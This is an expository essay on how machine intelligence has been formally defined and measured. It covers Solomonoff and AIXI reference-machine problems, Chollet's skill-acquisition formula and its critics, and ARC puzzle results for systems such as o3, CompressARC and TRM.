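The 2015 results show that bad reference machines exist, but not that an evaluator is likely to pick one. Nobody would choose a machine that sends AIXI to hell, and the existence of such machines is no reason to distrust the ones evaluators would choose.

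Whether a machine counts as rigged is less obvious than these examples suggest. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On another universal machine, which Neth calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. "Grue" sounds contrived to us because we define it using "green" and "blue", but a language that started with "grue" would need a longer definition for "green". Similarly, which program is shorter depends on which operations are built into the machine.

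Defenders of Solomonoff's theory reply that predictions based on different reference machines converge as data accumulate. Neth answers that this holds for the ideal predictors, which nobody can compute, and that their computable approximations don't always converge. People who test agents can't rely on convergence either, because every usable test is computable.

Smaller disagreements in ranking can arise without a gruesome machine. Agents A and B swapped ranks because each program length changed by 3 bits or less, and program lengths differ by far more than that between ordinary programming languages. Legg and Veness's contrast between Lisp-like and Prolog-like machines is one example.

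So we can infer little from the extreme results about how ordinary reference machines would rank a fast learner against an agent that ignores its observations. Very probably, all ordinary machines would rank the learner higher. The risk that the ranking will change with the machine is greatest when comparing two capable agents with different strengths, which is also the comparison people most want to make.

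### Does the theory support Occam's razor?

If no reference machine is the natural choice, the case for universal intelligence depends more heavily on the idea that simple environments should get more weight. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter defended such weights by arguing that they respect both Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest.

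Sterkenburg asks what Occam's razor contributes to Solomonoff's ideal predictors, whose main virtue is that they eventually make the right predictions on every computable sequence. The proof requires only that each computable hypothesis has some positive weight, however small, so that the evidence can eventually favour the true one. The simple hypotheses don't have to start with more. In Rathmanner and Hutter's terms, the guarantee comes entirely from Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the evidence.

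"Simple" may not mean much here anyway. The weights of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so nearly all of them must be tiny. Some language gives short descriptions to whichever hypotheses get the larger weights. Sterkenburg observes that every predictor therefore favors hypotheses that are simple by some measure, which makes "prefer simplicity" empty advice until someone says which measures are legitimate.

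The same problem affects the claim that AIXI is an ideal for real systems to approach. Hutter, Quarel and Catt's 2024 textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still describes AIXI as "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *new intro textbook on aixi* describes the book as less optimistic about convergence guarantees because it came after the 2015 results. Sterkenburg, writing about Solomonoff's predictors, objects that there are infinitely many gold standards of this kind. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to one of them, given a suitable machine and suitable limits on computing time, so telling engineers to approach the ideal doesn't yet tell them to do anything in particular.

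The textbook also calls Occam's razor the most important philosophical tool for science. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski quote this remark and disagree. They see no good reason to expect the truth to be simple, and they note that scientists find both simplicity and complexity, as in particles and galaxies. They also question why a scientist should choose one hypothesis instead of reporting what follows from every plausible hypothesis that fits the data.

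Their own field gives them good reason to care. In July 2025, only 67.1% of households responded to the Current Population Survey, a major source of American economic statistics. Researchers often assume that people who don't answer resemble otherwise similar people who do. That may well be the simplest hypothesis, but they can't confirm it from the answers they receive, and a larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't help.

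Legg and Hutter can partly reply that they aim to reward agents that use Occam's razor, which doesn't require simple environments to be more common in the world. But it is hard to see why using the razor would be intelligent if it didn't tend to succeed. Dominitz and Manski do accept one defence of simplicity, which Sterkenburg drew from machine learning theory and which doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But that defence concerns how a learner should choose among hypotheses, not how much weight an evaluator should give each environment.

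### Comparing agents without weights

Dominitz and Manski propose decision theory as an alternative. Its first step, which needs no weights, is to discard every option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. Applied to agents, this step would rank one agent above another if the first did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, as agent C did against A in the opening example.

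C beat A only because the example had just two environments. Over all computable environments, this rule ranks no agent above any other. Hutter had proved that no agent beats AIXI, and Leike and Hutter showed that the same is true of every agent. Suppose agent Y seems to beat agent X. The two must act differently at some point in some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to any agent that acts as X does and 0 forever to any other. Y does worse than X there, so Y doesn't beat X.

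Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, found a way to rank all agents without a reference machine, at least when neither agents nor environments involve chance. He objected that Legg and Hutter's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. He proposed treating environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, or for a tie. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 leaves it essentially the same.

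Counting votes is hard because there are infinitely many voters and each side may have infinitely many votes. Alexander wanted a method that respects unanimous votes and decides between any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two. According to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, any such method with finitely many voters and at least three candidates is a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything. Alexander's elections have three candidates: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equal. A dictator would be a single environment, which is a poor test because some agent that ignores its observations and replays the right actions will match any other agent there.

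With infinitely many voters, methods without a dictator exist. Each corresponds to a free ultrafilter, which can be read as a list of the groups of environments whose votes are enough to win. For any group, the list contains either that group or the group of all remaining environments, but not both. Adding environments to a winning group leaves it winning, and the environments that two winning groups share also form a winning group. No single environment is a winning group. These rules guarantee that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

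Different free ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose the environments are numbered, and A earns more reward in all the odd-numbered ones and B in all the even-numbered ones. Under some free ultrafilters the odd-numbered environments decide the ranking and A wins, while under the others the even-numbered ones decide it and B wins. The other half then has no influence, so an agent that acts like A in the odd-numbered environments and like B in the even-numbered ones only ties with the winner. Logicians have also proved that nobody can write down a specific free ultrafilter, so the method can't settle an actual comparison.

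Alexander doesn't regard the choice as a defect. He suggests that different electorates, each a list of environments and an ultrafilter, might measure different types of intelligence, and that one agent could rank above another on one type and below it on a different type. He also expects any such comparison to involve other hidden choices. For example, if environments can punish as well as reward, an agent that stops after earning a total of 1 may be wiser or less capable than one that carries on, depending on how much risk the evaluator will accept.

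## 2019: Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills

The measures so far score an agent on how well it performs, regardless of how it came to perform that way. Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought they left out the most important thing, the ability to acquire skills. In his view, intelligence is that ability, and a skill is only its product. He split Legg and Hutter's definition into two ideas. "Achieving goals" is about skill, while "a wide range of environments" is about generality, which requires an agent to learn tasks it doesn't know in advance.

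Psychologists had said similar things long before Chollet. Legg and Hutter quote H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and say that views differ fundamentally on whether intelligence is present ability or the ability to gain new abilities. Chollet added a formula that lowers a system's score for what it already knew and for the practice it had.

### Buying skill

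In 1973 Allen Newell, an AI pioneer, listed the abilities that psychologists had found in chess players, including planning, complex perception and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to play well. Deep Blue lacked most of these abilities, but it beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves. According to Chollet, the researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but hardly anything about human thought.

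Their assumption came from a sound inference about people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things in the same way. The inference fails for machines because a machine can get the skill without that general ability.

Chollet describes two ways to give a machine skill. One is for developers to build in the answers, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. Chollet thinks the only intelligence in such cases is the engineer's, and that the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

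Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more training data. For example, a program could store an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and respond to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would never improve, because its rule for judging similarity never changes.

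Chollet's main recent case was OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a team battle game. It had trained on 45,000 years of play and could beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet suggested testing such a system on how efficiently it could master new characters, since a strong human player can do well with one on the first try.

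These cases show that high skill doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it can still be evidence of intelligence when training data or programming alone would have struggled to produce it. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations weren't enough to teach a neural network to drive by imitation alone. If a system drove well after a hundred lessons, its skill would be strong evidence of intelligence, provided its developers hadn't programmed in most of that skill.

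The argument also offers another explanation for Turing's observation that people stop calling a machine intelligent once they understand how it works. Turing attributed this partly to the observer's state of mind. Chollet thinks people have a good reason to change their minds, because they have discovered that the intelligence belonged to whoever built the machine. If he is right, they are correcting a mistake about the machine, and it would be a mistake no matter who was observing.

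### New to the system and to its developers

Chollet classifies systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position doesn't generalise, because nothing in the game is uncertain. An image classifier trained on many labelled photos of cats and dogs can label new ones, which Chollet calls local generalisation, or robustness.

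Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means coping with a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers couldn't have foreseen. For example, a robot with this ability could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly some other animals.

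A situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photos and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. Those photos are all new to the program, but its success on them shows very little because the engineer has already studied them. Chollet therefore in effect treats the developers as part of the system. He wants tests of "developer-aware generalization", which use only situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

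Adding more tasks to a test doesn't solve the problem if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare for each one. New levels of a familiar game aren't enough either, since developers who have the program that generates the levels can produce as much practice material as they like.

### The formula

Chollet's formal definition attributes intelligence to the system and skill to the program it writes to perform the task, which he calls a skill program. For example, the system could be a learning algorithm, and the skill program a neural network it produces to play a game. In training, the task presents a situation, the skill program responds, and the task returns a score and feedback, which the system uses to update itself before writing the next version. When training ends, the evaluator freezes the last version and runs it on new situations. Skill is this program's average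 total score over all possible evaluation runs.

For each task, the evaluator chooses a skill threshold θ, above which the task counts as solved, and a value ω for reaching it. A system's scope is the set of tasks that the evaluator values and the system can learn to the required level. A curriculum is the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback in the system's training.

The other quantities use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and M₀ the system before training. K(S | R) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given R as input. It is small if R already contains most of S.

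Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when both the training program and the initial system are available:

GD = K(S | R, M₀) / K(S).

(Chollet describes it as the share "explained" by them, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) It is 0 if the simplest program that was perfect in training is also good enough in the evaluation. A version without M₀ measures difficulty regardless of what the system knew.

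Priors are the share of the solution that the initial system already contains:

P = [K(S) − K(S | M₀)] / K(S).

Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly affects P, so knowing a lot about botany adds almost nothing to a system's P when it learns chess.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If Mₜ is the system at step t and dₜ is the data it receives there, then

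E = Σₜ [K(S | Mₜ) − K(S | Mₜ, dₜ)] / K(S).

If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten steps, another ninety steps of the same material don't count against it. All hundred steps count against a slower learner that needs them, because the material still contains something new to it.

The intelligence of a system is then

I = average over tasks in scope of ω × θ × Σ_C Pr(C) × GD / (P + E).

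The sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system to the threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A learner that reaches the threshold in only half its training runs therefore gets about half the credit. A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

### Why the simplest program may fail

Chollet measures difficulty from the simplest program that fits the training data, which seems odd because Occam's razor suggests that this program should generalise well. He shows why it may not with an example of three labelled points on a line: −0.75 is false, 0.15 is true and −0.1 is true. A system that trains on −0.75 and 0.15 could use the very short rule "true if x is above 0", which gets −0.1 wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to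 0.15. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that wasn't needed in the past.

The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but this doesn't directly contradict Legg and Hutter, who weight environments to reward agents that use Occam's razor. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and the nearest-point program wrong. AIXI also keeps the longer hypotheses that fit its observations, so it doesn't rely only on the shortest one.

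### A worked example

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and the best training program supplies 600 of those bits. Call three systems Novice, Veteran and Insider. Novice starts with 100 of the 600 bits that training could teach, and Veteran starts with 500 of them. Insider starts with 100 of them and another 200 bits that the training program doesn't contain. All three take in 300 bits of relevant information during training and reliably reach the same skill. (They don't have to find the shortest solution, only one that is good enough.)

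| | Novice | Veteran | Insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Veteran scores half as much as Novice because it had more help for the same result. Insider scores lowest, although it knew less than Veteran at the start, because its extra knowledge raises its priors and makes the task less difficult for it, each of which lowers its score. A system that starts with the whole solution has priors of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so it scores 0 even if it performs perfectly.

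An employer who needed only this task done would have no reason to prefer Novice to Veteran, since both reach the same skill from the same amount of information. The score is more useful for predicting how they would do on tasks where Veteran's knowledge doesn't help.

The formula leaves a lot to the evaluator, who chooses thresholds and values that Chollet calls subjective. The choice of threshold can decide which of two learners ranks higher, because one may be the first to play passably and the other the first to play well. The score also depends on the teacher, since a better curriculum increases the intelligence that a system displays. If two learners start out identical, the one with the better teacher could therefore score higher.

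The formula averages only over tasks a system can learn, so it doesn't penalise a system that can learn very few. A system with one task in its scope could outscore a person. Chollet avoids this by comparing systems only over a scope they share and at a skill threshold they can all reach.

### The reference machine returns

In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) discusses the definition in a dialogue with a former student, Quisani. He finds it hard to deny that efficient skill acquisition is one sign of intelligence, but he doesn't think the formula is sound. Changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but it can change a ratio of two complexities almost completely.

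Gurevich gives the example of a task whose difficulty is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. Another language might make every program a million bits longer, for instance by requiring a long preamble. The difficulty then becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that was nearly the easiest possible is now nearly the hardest.

Such a change can also reverse a ranking. On the ordinary machine, Veteran's ratio of missing bits to bits of priors and experience is 400/800, or 0.5, and Insider's is 200/600, or about 0.33. The preamble adds a million to the missing bits but cancels out of priors and experience, because each of those is a difference between two program lengths. Veteran's ratio becomes 1,000,400/800, or about 1,250, and Insider's becomes 1,000,200/600, or about 1,667, which ranks Insider above Veteran.

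Quisani replies that one could fix a language with little built-in information. Gurevich accepts this in principle, and it is a reasonable answer to such an artificial language. But Chollet still needs the same concession as Legg and Hutter, even though he looks at efficiency instead of success.

Gurevich also objects that no program can even estimate K to within a fixed number of bits. If one could, a short search program could use the estimates to find and print a string that takes more bits to describe than the search program contains. But the search program would itself be a description of that string, which is a contradiction.

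This is a bigger practical problem for Chollet than for Legg and Hutter. Legg and Veness worked around it by running agents on random programs. Chollet's formula depends on how much of a solution a system already contains, and running the system doesn't reveal that directly.

Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can motivate Chollet's approach but isn't its real foundation, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. Chollet had written that he wasn't proposing the "one true" definition, only one useful for guiding research and building tests. That is a fair answer if the aim is to design better tests, but it means Chollet can't also claim to have discovered what intelligence is.

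### Humans as the frame of reference

Chollet calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming and throwing would probably correlate, so we could speak of general fitness, but a very fit person still couldn't survive on Venus. Human bodies can do far more than the tasks they evolved for, yet they suit only a tiny part of the universe.

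Chollet thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle shape puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

Legg and Hutter could accept all of this. They had suggested that humans might not score very high on their scale, and a low score would indicate specialisation. Chollet's stronger argument is that people decide what to measure by human standards. Psychologists validate intelligence tests by checking whether they predict things that people value, such as success at school. People also readily see intelligence in tool use but not in an octopus's camouflage, which is complex and adaptable but unlike anything they do themselves. He argues that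 a human frame of reference is necessary because human tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present.

This is a good reason to begin with human-like intelligence, but it doesn't show that a wider scale is impossible. To say that people are bad at four-dimensional puzzles, Chollet already has to judge them on tasks outside their usual range.

### Core knowledge

A fair comparison between people and machines has to allow for what people know at birth. Chollet takes his account of this from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the innate assumptions on which human thinking builds. It describes four systems:

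- **Objects:** things hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect each other by contact.
- **Agents:** some things have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- **Number:** small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Space:** things have distances and directions, and can be inside or outside one another.

Chollet expects the list to be short and largely shared with other primates, because evolution can build in only what stays the same over very long periods. But the list isn't settled. Gurevich quotes the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who say there may be a fifth system, for thinking about social partners.

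Comparing systems with the same priors would avoid much of the problem of measuring those priors. If two systems start with the same relevant knowledge and learn the same tasks to the same level, the one that needs less experience is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, whatever the exact value of P. He therefore recommends tests that assume only core knowledge and don't use language, arrows or pictures of cats, which people have to learn about.

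Chollet distinguishes innate knowledge about the world from innate strategies for learning, and says an evaluator should control only for the knowledge, because the strategies are intelligence. But he admits that the boundary is fluid. The brain's navigation circuits, for example, could count as knowledge of space or as a way of learning about it. His formula doesn't make this distinction, since anything in the initial system that shortens the description of the solution raises P, even if it is part of the learning algorithm.

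A test based on human core knowledge puts nonhuman minds at a disadvantage. Chollet accepts this for systems with fewer priors than humans and says evaluators should consider it when interpreting their scores. An octopus that failed such a test might still efficiently learn tasks that suit octopuses.

The formula doesn't refer to humans, so an evaluator could use another scope and other values. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, adopt the definition partly because they see it as "largely agnostic" to anthropocentric ideas of intelligence. They point out that chimpanzees can learn sign language, but much more slowly than humans, and suggest that chimpanzees are less intelligent in that domain. By Chollet's definition, this doesn't follow from speed alone, because the comparison must also adjust for any extra knowledge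 relevant to language that human infants are born with.

Using humans as the reference point may also lead evaluators to underrate AI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a *Nature* commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen. They argue that fair comparisons, free of anthropocentric bias, show that some AI systems are already generally intelligent. Chollet also wants fair comparisons, but he bases fairness on shared human priors. Anyone who thinks a machine can be generally intelligent in a different way from a person will find that too restrictive.

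### Wang's earlier definition

The AI researcher Pei Wang had emphasised learning long before Chollet. In 1995 he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He defended essentially the same definition in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), three months before Chollet's paper appeared.

Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* locates intelligence in the relation between a system's behaviour and its experience. Wang calls a conventional program "instinctive", however capable it is, because it always gives the same solution to the same problem. An intelligent system adapts, changing its solutions as it gains experience. Deep Blue would be instinctive on this account if it always played the same move in the same position.

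This relation holds between what happens to a system and what the system then does, not between the system and an evaluator. An exact duplicate with the same experiences would adapt in the same way, so Wang's definition is compatible with the view that intelligence is a property of the system.

Wang's measure of degree, by contrast, depends on which other systems are in the comparison. A system that is more intelligent than m of n comparable systems has a degree of m/n. If it outdoes 6 of 8 others, its degree is 0.75, but if two better systems are added, its degree falls to 0.6 even though the system hasn't changed. Legg and Hutter had rejected IQ scores for machines because those scores also depend on the comparison group.

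Wang's definition also takes scarce resources into account, whereas Chollet's formula counts only information. Chollet says other versions could include computing time, energy and risk. A system that learns from three examples after a year of calculation could score very well on Chollet's formula, but Wang would count its inefficient use of resources against it.

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin suggest that success at tasks should count for slightly more than Wang allows, partly because we give it more weight when we call animals and human experts intelligent. The point also applies to Chollet, whose formula can give an expert no credit for being good at something.

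### Is knowledge part of the agent or a cost?

Both Chollet and Legg and Hutter reward fast learning, but they disagree about how to count what a system knew before the test began. Legg and Hutter identify an agent with its policy, so its prior knowledge is part of the agent, and the rewards that knowledge brings count in full. In Chollet's formula, relevant prior knowledge counts against the system. Legg and Hutter had distinguished intelligence from experience, but their formula doesn't, because an agent that already knows the answer can start collecting rewards sooner than one that has to find it.

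They rely on breadth to keep specialists from scoring well. In the game with two coins, an agent that always guesses two heads does well if the coins favour heads, but earns only 0.04 per round if each coin lands tails 80% of the time. An agent that counts heads can learn to do well in both games, so it scores higher overall if the games count equally, and nobody has to ask what either agent knew. The approach fails only when the stored knowledge is very broad, as with the table that copies AIXI's first moves, which Chollet would score close to zero.

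Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult and find that it depends on how much time the child has to learn. Their formula treats a newborn and an adult as two agents with different policies. The newborn gets credit for everything it would go on to learn in each environment, but it misses rewards in the meantime, so it would probably score lower. Chollet doesn't count ignorance against a system, so a newborn could score higher than an adult on a task the adult already knows a lot about, provided that the newborn can eventually learn it without too much experience.

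Chess skill adds as little to a master's universal intelligence as it did to Deep Blue's. On Chollet's formula, the result depends on when the evaluator starts counting the master's experience. If the count starts before the first lesson, the master may look like Novice, with a ratio of 1. If it starts today, the master already has the solution, and the ratio is close to 0. Chollet would test the master on something unfamiliar, where knowing chess openings would barely lower the score. That is sensible, but it makes the master's chess only evidence of an ability to learn, which the test has to measure on other tasks.

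A pretrained model is a neural network that developers train on a huge body of data, such as text from the internet, before anyone gives it the task in question. For Legg and Hutter, the trained network is the agent, and how long its training took doesn't matter. Under Chollet's definition, the evaluator has to account for the training, and can do so in two ways. If the evaluator treats the learning algorithm as the system, the training data count as experience. If the evaluator treats the finished network as the system, what it learned counts as priors and also lowers the difficulty of the task, so the score can be much lower.

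In 2019 Chollet treated a finished game-playing network as a skill program, with no intelligence. That classification fits less well for a network that can learn a new task from a few examples in its input, because in his account only the intelligent system learns new tasks. If the evaluator treats the network as the system, its prior knowledge, P, should include everything relevant that it learned in training, which nobody can list. In practice, the evaluator can instead choose tasks on which that knowledge is unlikely to help.

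## From 2019: ARC puzzles as an attempt to control for knowledge and practice

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test meant to give neither people nor machines an advantage from what they already know. It consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Researchers now call it ARC-AGI-1 because it has successors.

### One puzzle from start to finish

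In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) describe a puzzle they call "Color the Boxes". The solver gets a few examples, each pairing an input grid with its output grid. In every input, two light blue rows and two light blue columns divide the grid into nine boxes, as on a noughts and crosses board. The output keeps the lines and colours the boxes. Comparing the examples, a person notices that the corner boxes are always black and the middle one is always magenta. The other four are red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left.

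The solver then gets a new input and has to construct its output, choosing the height and width of the grid and the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts, and later competitions allow two. Each puzzle has a different rule, so solving one helps little with the next.

### What the design controls

"Color the Boxes" requires the solver to see the boxes as separate objects and to tell left from right. To control for priors, Chollet tried to restrict every puzzle to core knowledge of this kind.

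To control for experience, Chollet gave every solver the same few examples for each puzzle, 3.3 on average. He made most of the puzzles by hand so that developers couldn't reverse-engineer a program that generated them, and he kept 200 private. Of the 800 public puzzles, 400 form a training set, which developers can use to give a program the core knowledge it lacks.

The test score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which measures skill. It is evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense only if the solvers started with similar knowledge, which the test doesn't check. Chollet thought it generally impractical to quantify a system's priors in full, and he had no figure for how much generalisation each puzzle requires, so nobody has computed his formula for any system that has taken the test.

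The first competition, in 2020, exposed a gap in these controls. The winner solved 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations on grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries together solved 49%, mostly by variations on this method. The operations are priors in Chollet's sense, and developers could study 800 public puzzles before writing them. Keeping puzzles private stops developers from preparing for a particular puzzle, but they can still prepare for puzzles of the same kind.

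Scaling up models, another way to increase their skill, did not lead to high ARC scores, however. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up large language models, the networks behind chatbots, by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best ARC score rose only to about 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on its own.

### o3 and the 300 training puzzles

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, try a preview of o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles when it sampled 6 answers per puzzle, and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024. The second run used 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of text), about 170 times as many as the first.

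ARC Prize now requires cost alongside the score, as a rough indicator of efficiency. It puts the two runs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, and says it could pay a person about $5. But the figures for the runs depend partly on assumed prices. OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3, so ARC Prize used the prices of other models and changed them later. Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000 per puzzle for the same two runs. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a total of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize later raised that total to $66,772. Cost also measures computing, which Chollet's formula leaves out, and doesn't measure priors.

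OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. The rules allowed this, but Marcus objected in *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread* that viewers of OpenAI's announcement would have thought o3 took the test without practice, with a few examples, as a person does. He wanted to see the same model's score without the ARC training, and wrote that Chollet agreed. ARC Prize hadn't tested such a model.

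OpenAI staff replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But they could still have affected the score, because 300 ARC puzzles may be more relevant to ARC than a library of novels. Still, those 300 can't have contained the rules of 100 different puzzles, so the score is evidence that o3 could work out new rules.

*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that OpenAI didn't train the o3 model it released in April 2025 directly on ARC, and that the model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. We can't attribute the whole drop from the earlier model's score to the lack of training on ARC puzzles, because the released model was also tuned for chat and ran with less computing power.

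### Which humans?

Whether o3 had overtaken people depends on which people it is compared with. Two testers had scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, well above o3, but the average person does much worse. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five public puzzles each. With three attempts per puzzle, they solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles on average. About a quarter of the evaluation group left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the evaluation average would have been 55.9% if these people had failed every puzzle they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

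Yet for 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution. "Human performance" on the evaluation set can therefore mean 64%, for an average person, or almost 99%, for everyone together. o3 scored between the two, at 75.7%, but on different puzzles.

For ARC-AGI-2, the harder version that appeared in March 2025, ARC Prize paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles in person. It kept a candidate for the evaluation sets only if at least two of them had solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. After a final check, Chollet and colleagues could say that people had solved 100% of the puzzles, a figure guaranteed by the selection. It shows that ordinary people can solve the puzzles without training, but it isn't any individual's score. Participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. A system that scores 80% is therefore better than the typical participant but worse than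 the group, and an evaluator can truthfully report either comparison.

The study gave some support to Chollet's control for knowledge. Participants' performance had no clear relationship with any background they reported, including experience in programming and mathematics. But the participants differ from each other far less than any of them differs from a language model.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator presents the puzzles. People see coloured squares, while nearly all AI models get a table of digits, with one digit for each colour. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formats using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same style. On its medium setting, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when given digits, compared with 73.0% for people. It solved only 5.6% when given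 pictures, or 29.2% if it could also write and run programs.

Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of the grid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the second smallest of the digits that appeared least often. This gave the right answer, though the digits were supposed to be arbitrary labels for the colours. Such rules were much more common among the models than among people.

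Beger and colleagues describe these rules as different from what the designers intended, not as wrong. Using them wouldn't lower a system's score under Chollet's formula either, as long as they kept working on new grids. But a rule that sorts colours by number stops working when the evaluator renumbers the colours, which is a reason to prefer the intended rule regardless of the designers' taste.

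### Small networks with little or no outside data

If intelligence is efficiency, a tiny system that solves a fifth of the puzzles without any earlier training might be more intelligent than a huge one that solves most of them. Liao and Gu built a tiny system of this kind, CompressARC, a neural network with 76,000 parameters (the numbers that training changes). For each puzzle, the parameters start at random values, and the network trains only on that puzzle for about 20 minutes.

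CompressARC looks for a short description of the puzzle. The network turns random noise into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. The description specifies the noise and corrects every cell the network gets wrong in the grids it was given, and training shortens this description. Nothing constrains the missing answer directly, but a rule that explains the worked examples shortens the description, and the same rule tends to fill in the answer. In "Color the Boxes", the network had picked up the light blue lines after 50 training steps and the black corners after 200. By step 350 it was colouring the side boxes correctly, and by step 1,500 it had the whole answer, apart from occasional errors.

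CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. Chollet had doubted that the simplest program that fits the examples would generalise well. CompressARC only approximates the shortest description, but its score suggests that Occam's razor works on a fair number of ARC puzzles.

CompressARC has priors even though it trains on no outside data. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat all colours alike and to give equivalent results for rotated or flipped grids, and they used the public training puzzles to improve the design. When they trained a standard image network on one puzzle at a time, it solved 0.75% of the puzzles. Both networks had the same data, so CompressARC's higher score must come from what Liao and Gu built into it.

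*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters and revises a draft answer up to 16 times. It trains on ARC and ConceptARC puzzles, with 1,000 altered copies of each example in which the colours are changed or the grid is rotated or shifted. TRM therefore has to learn from experience that colour and orientation rarely matter, whereas CompressARC has this as a prior. Chollet's formula counts this knowledge against both systems.

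| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
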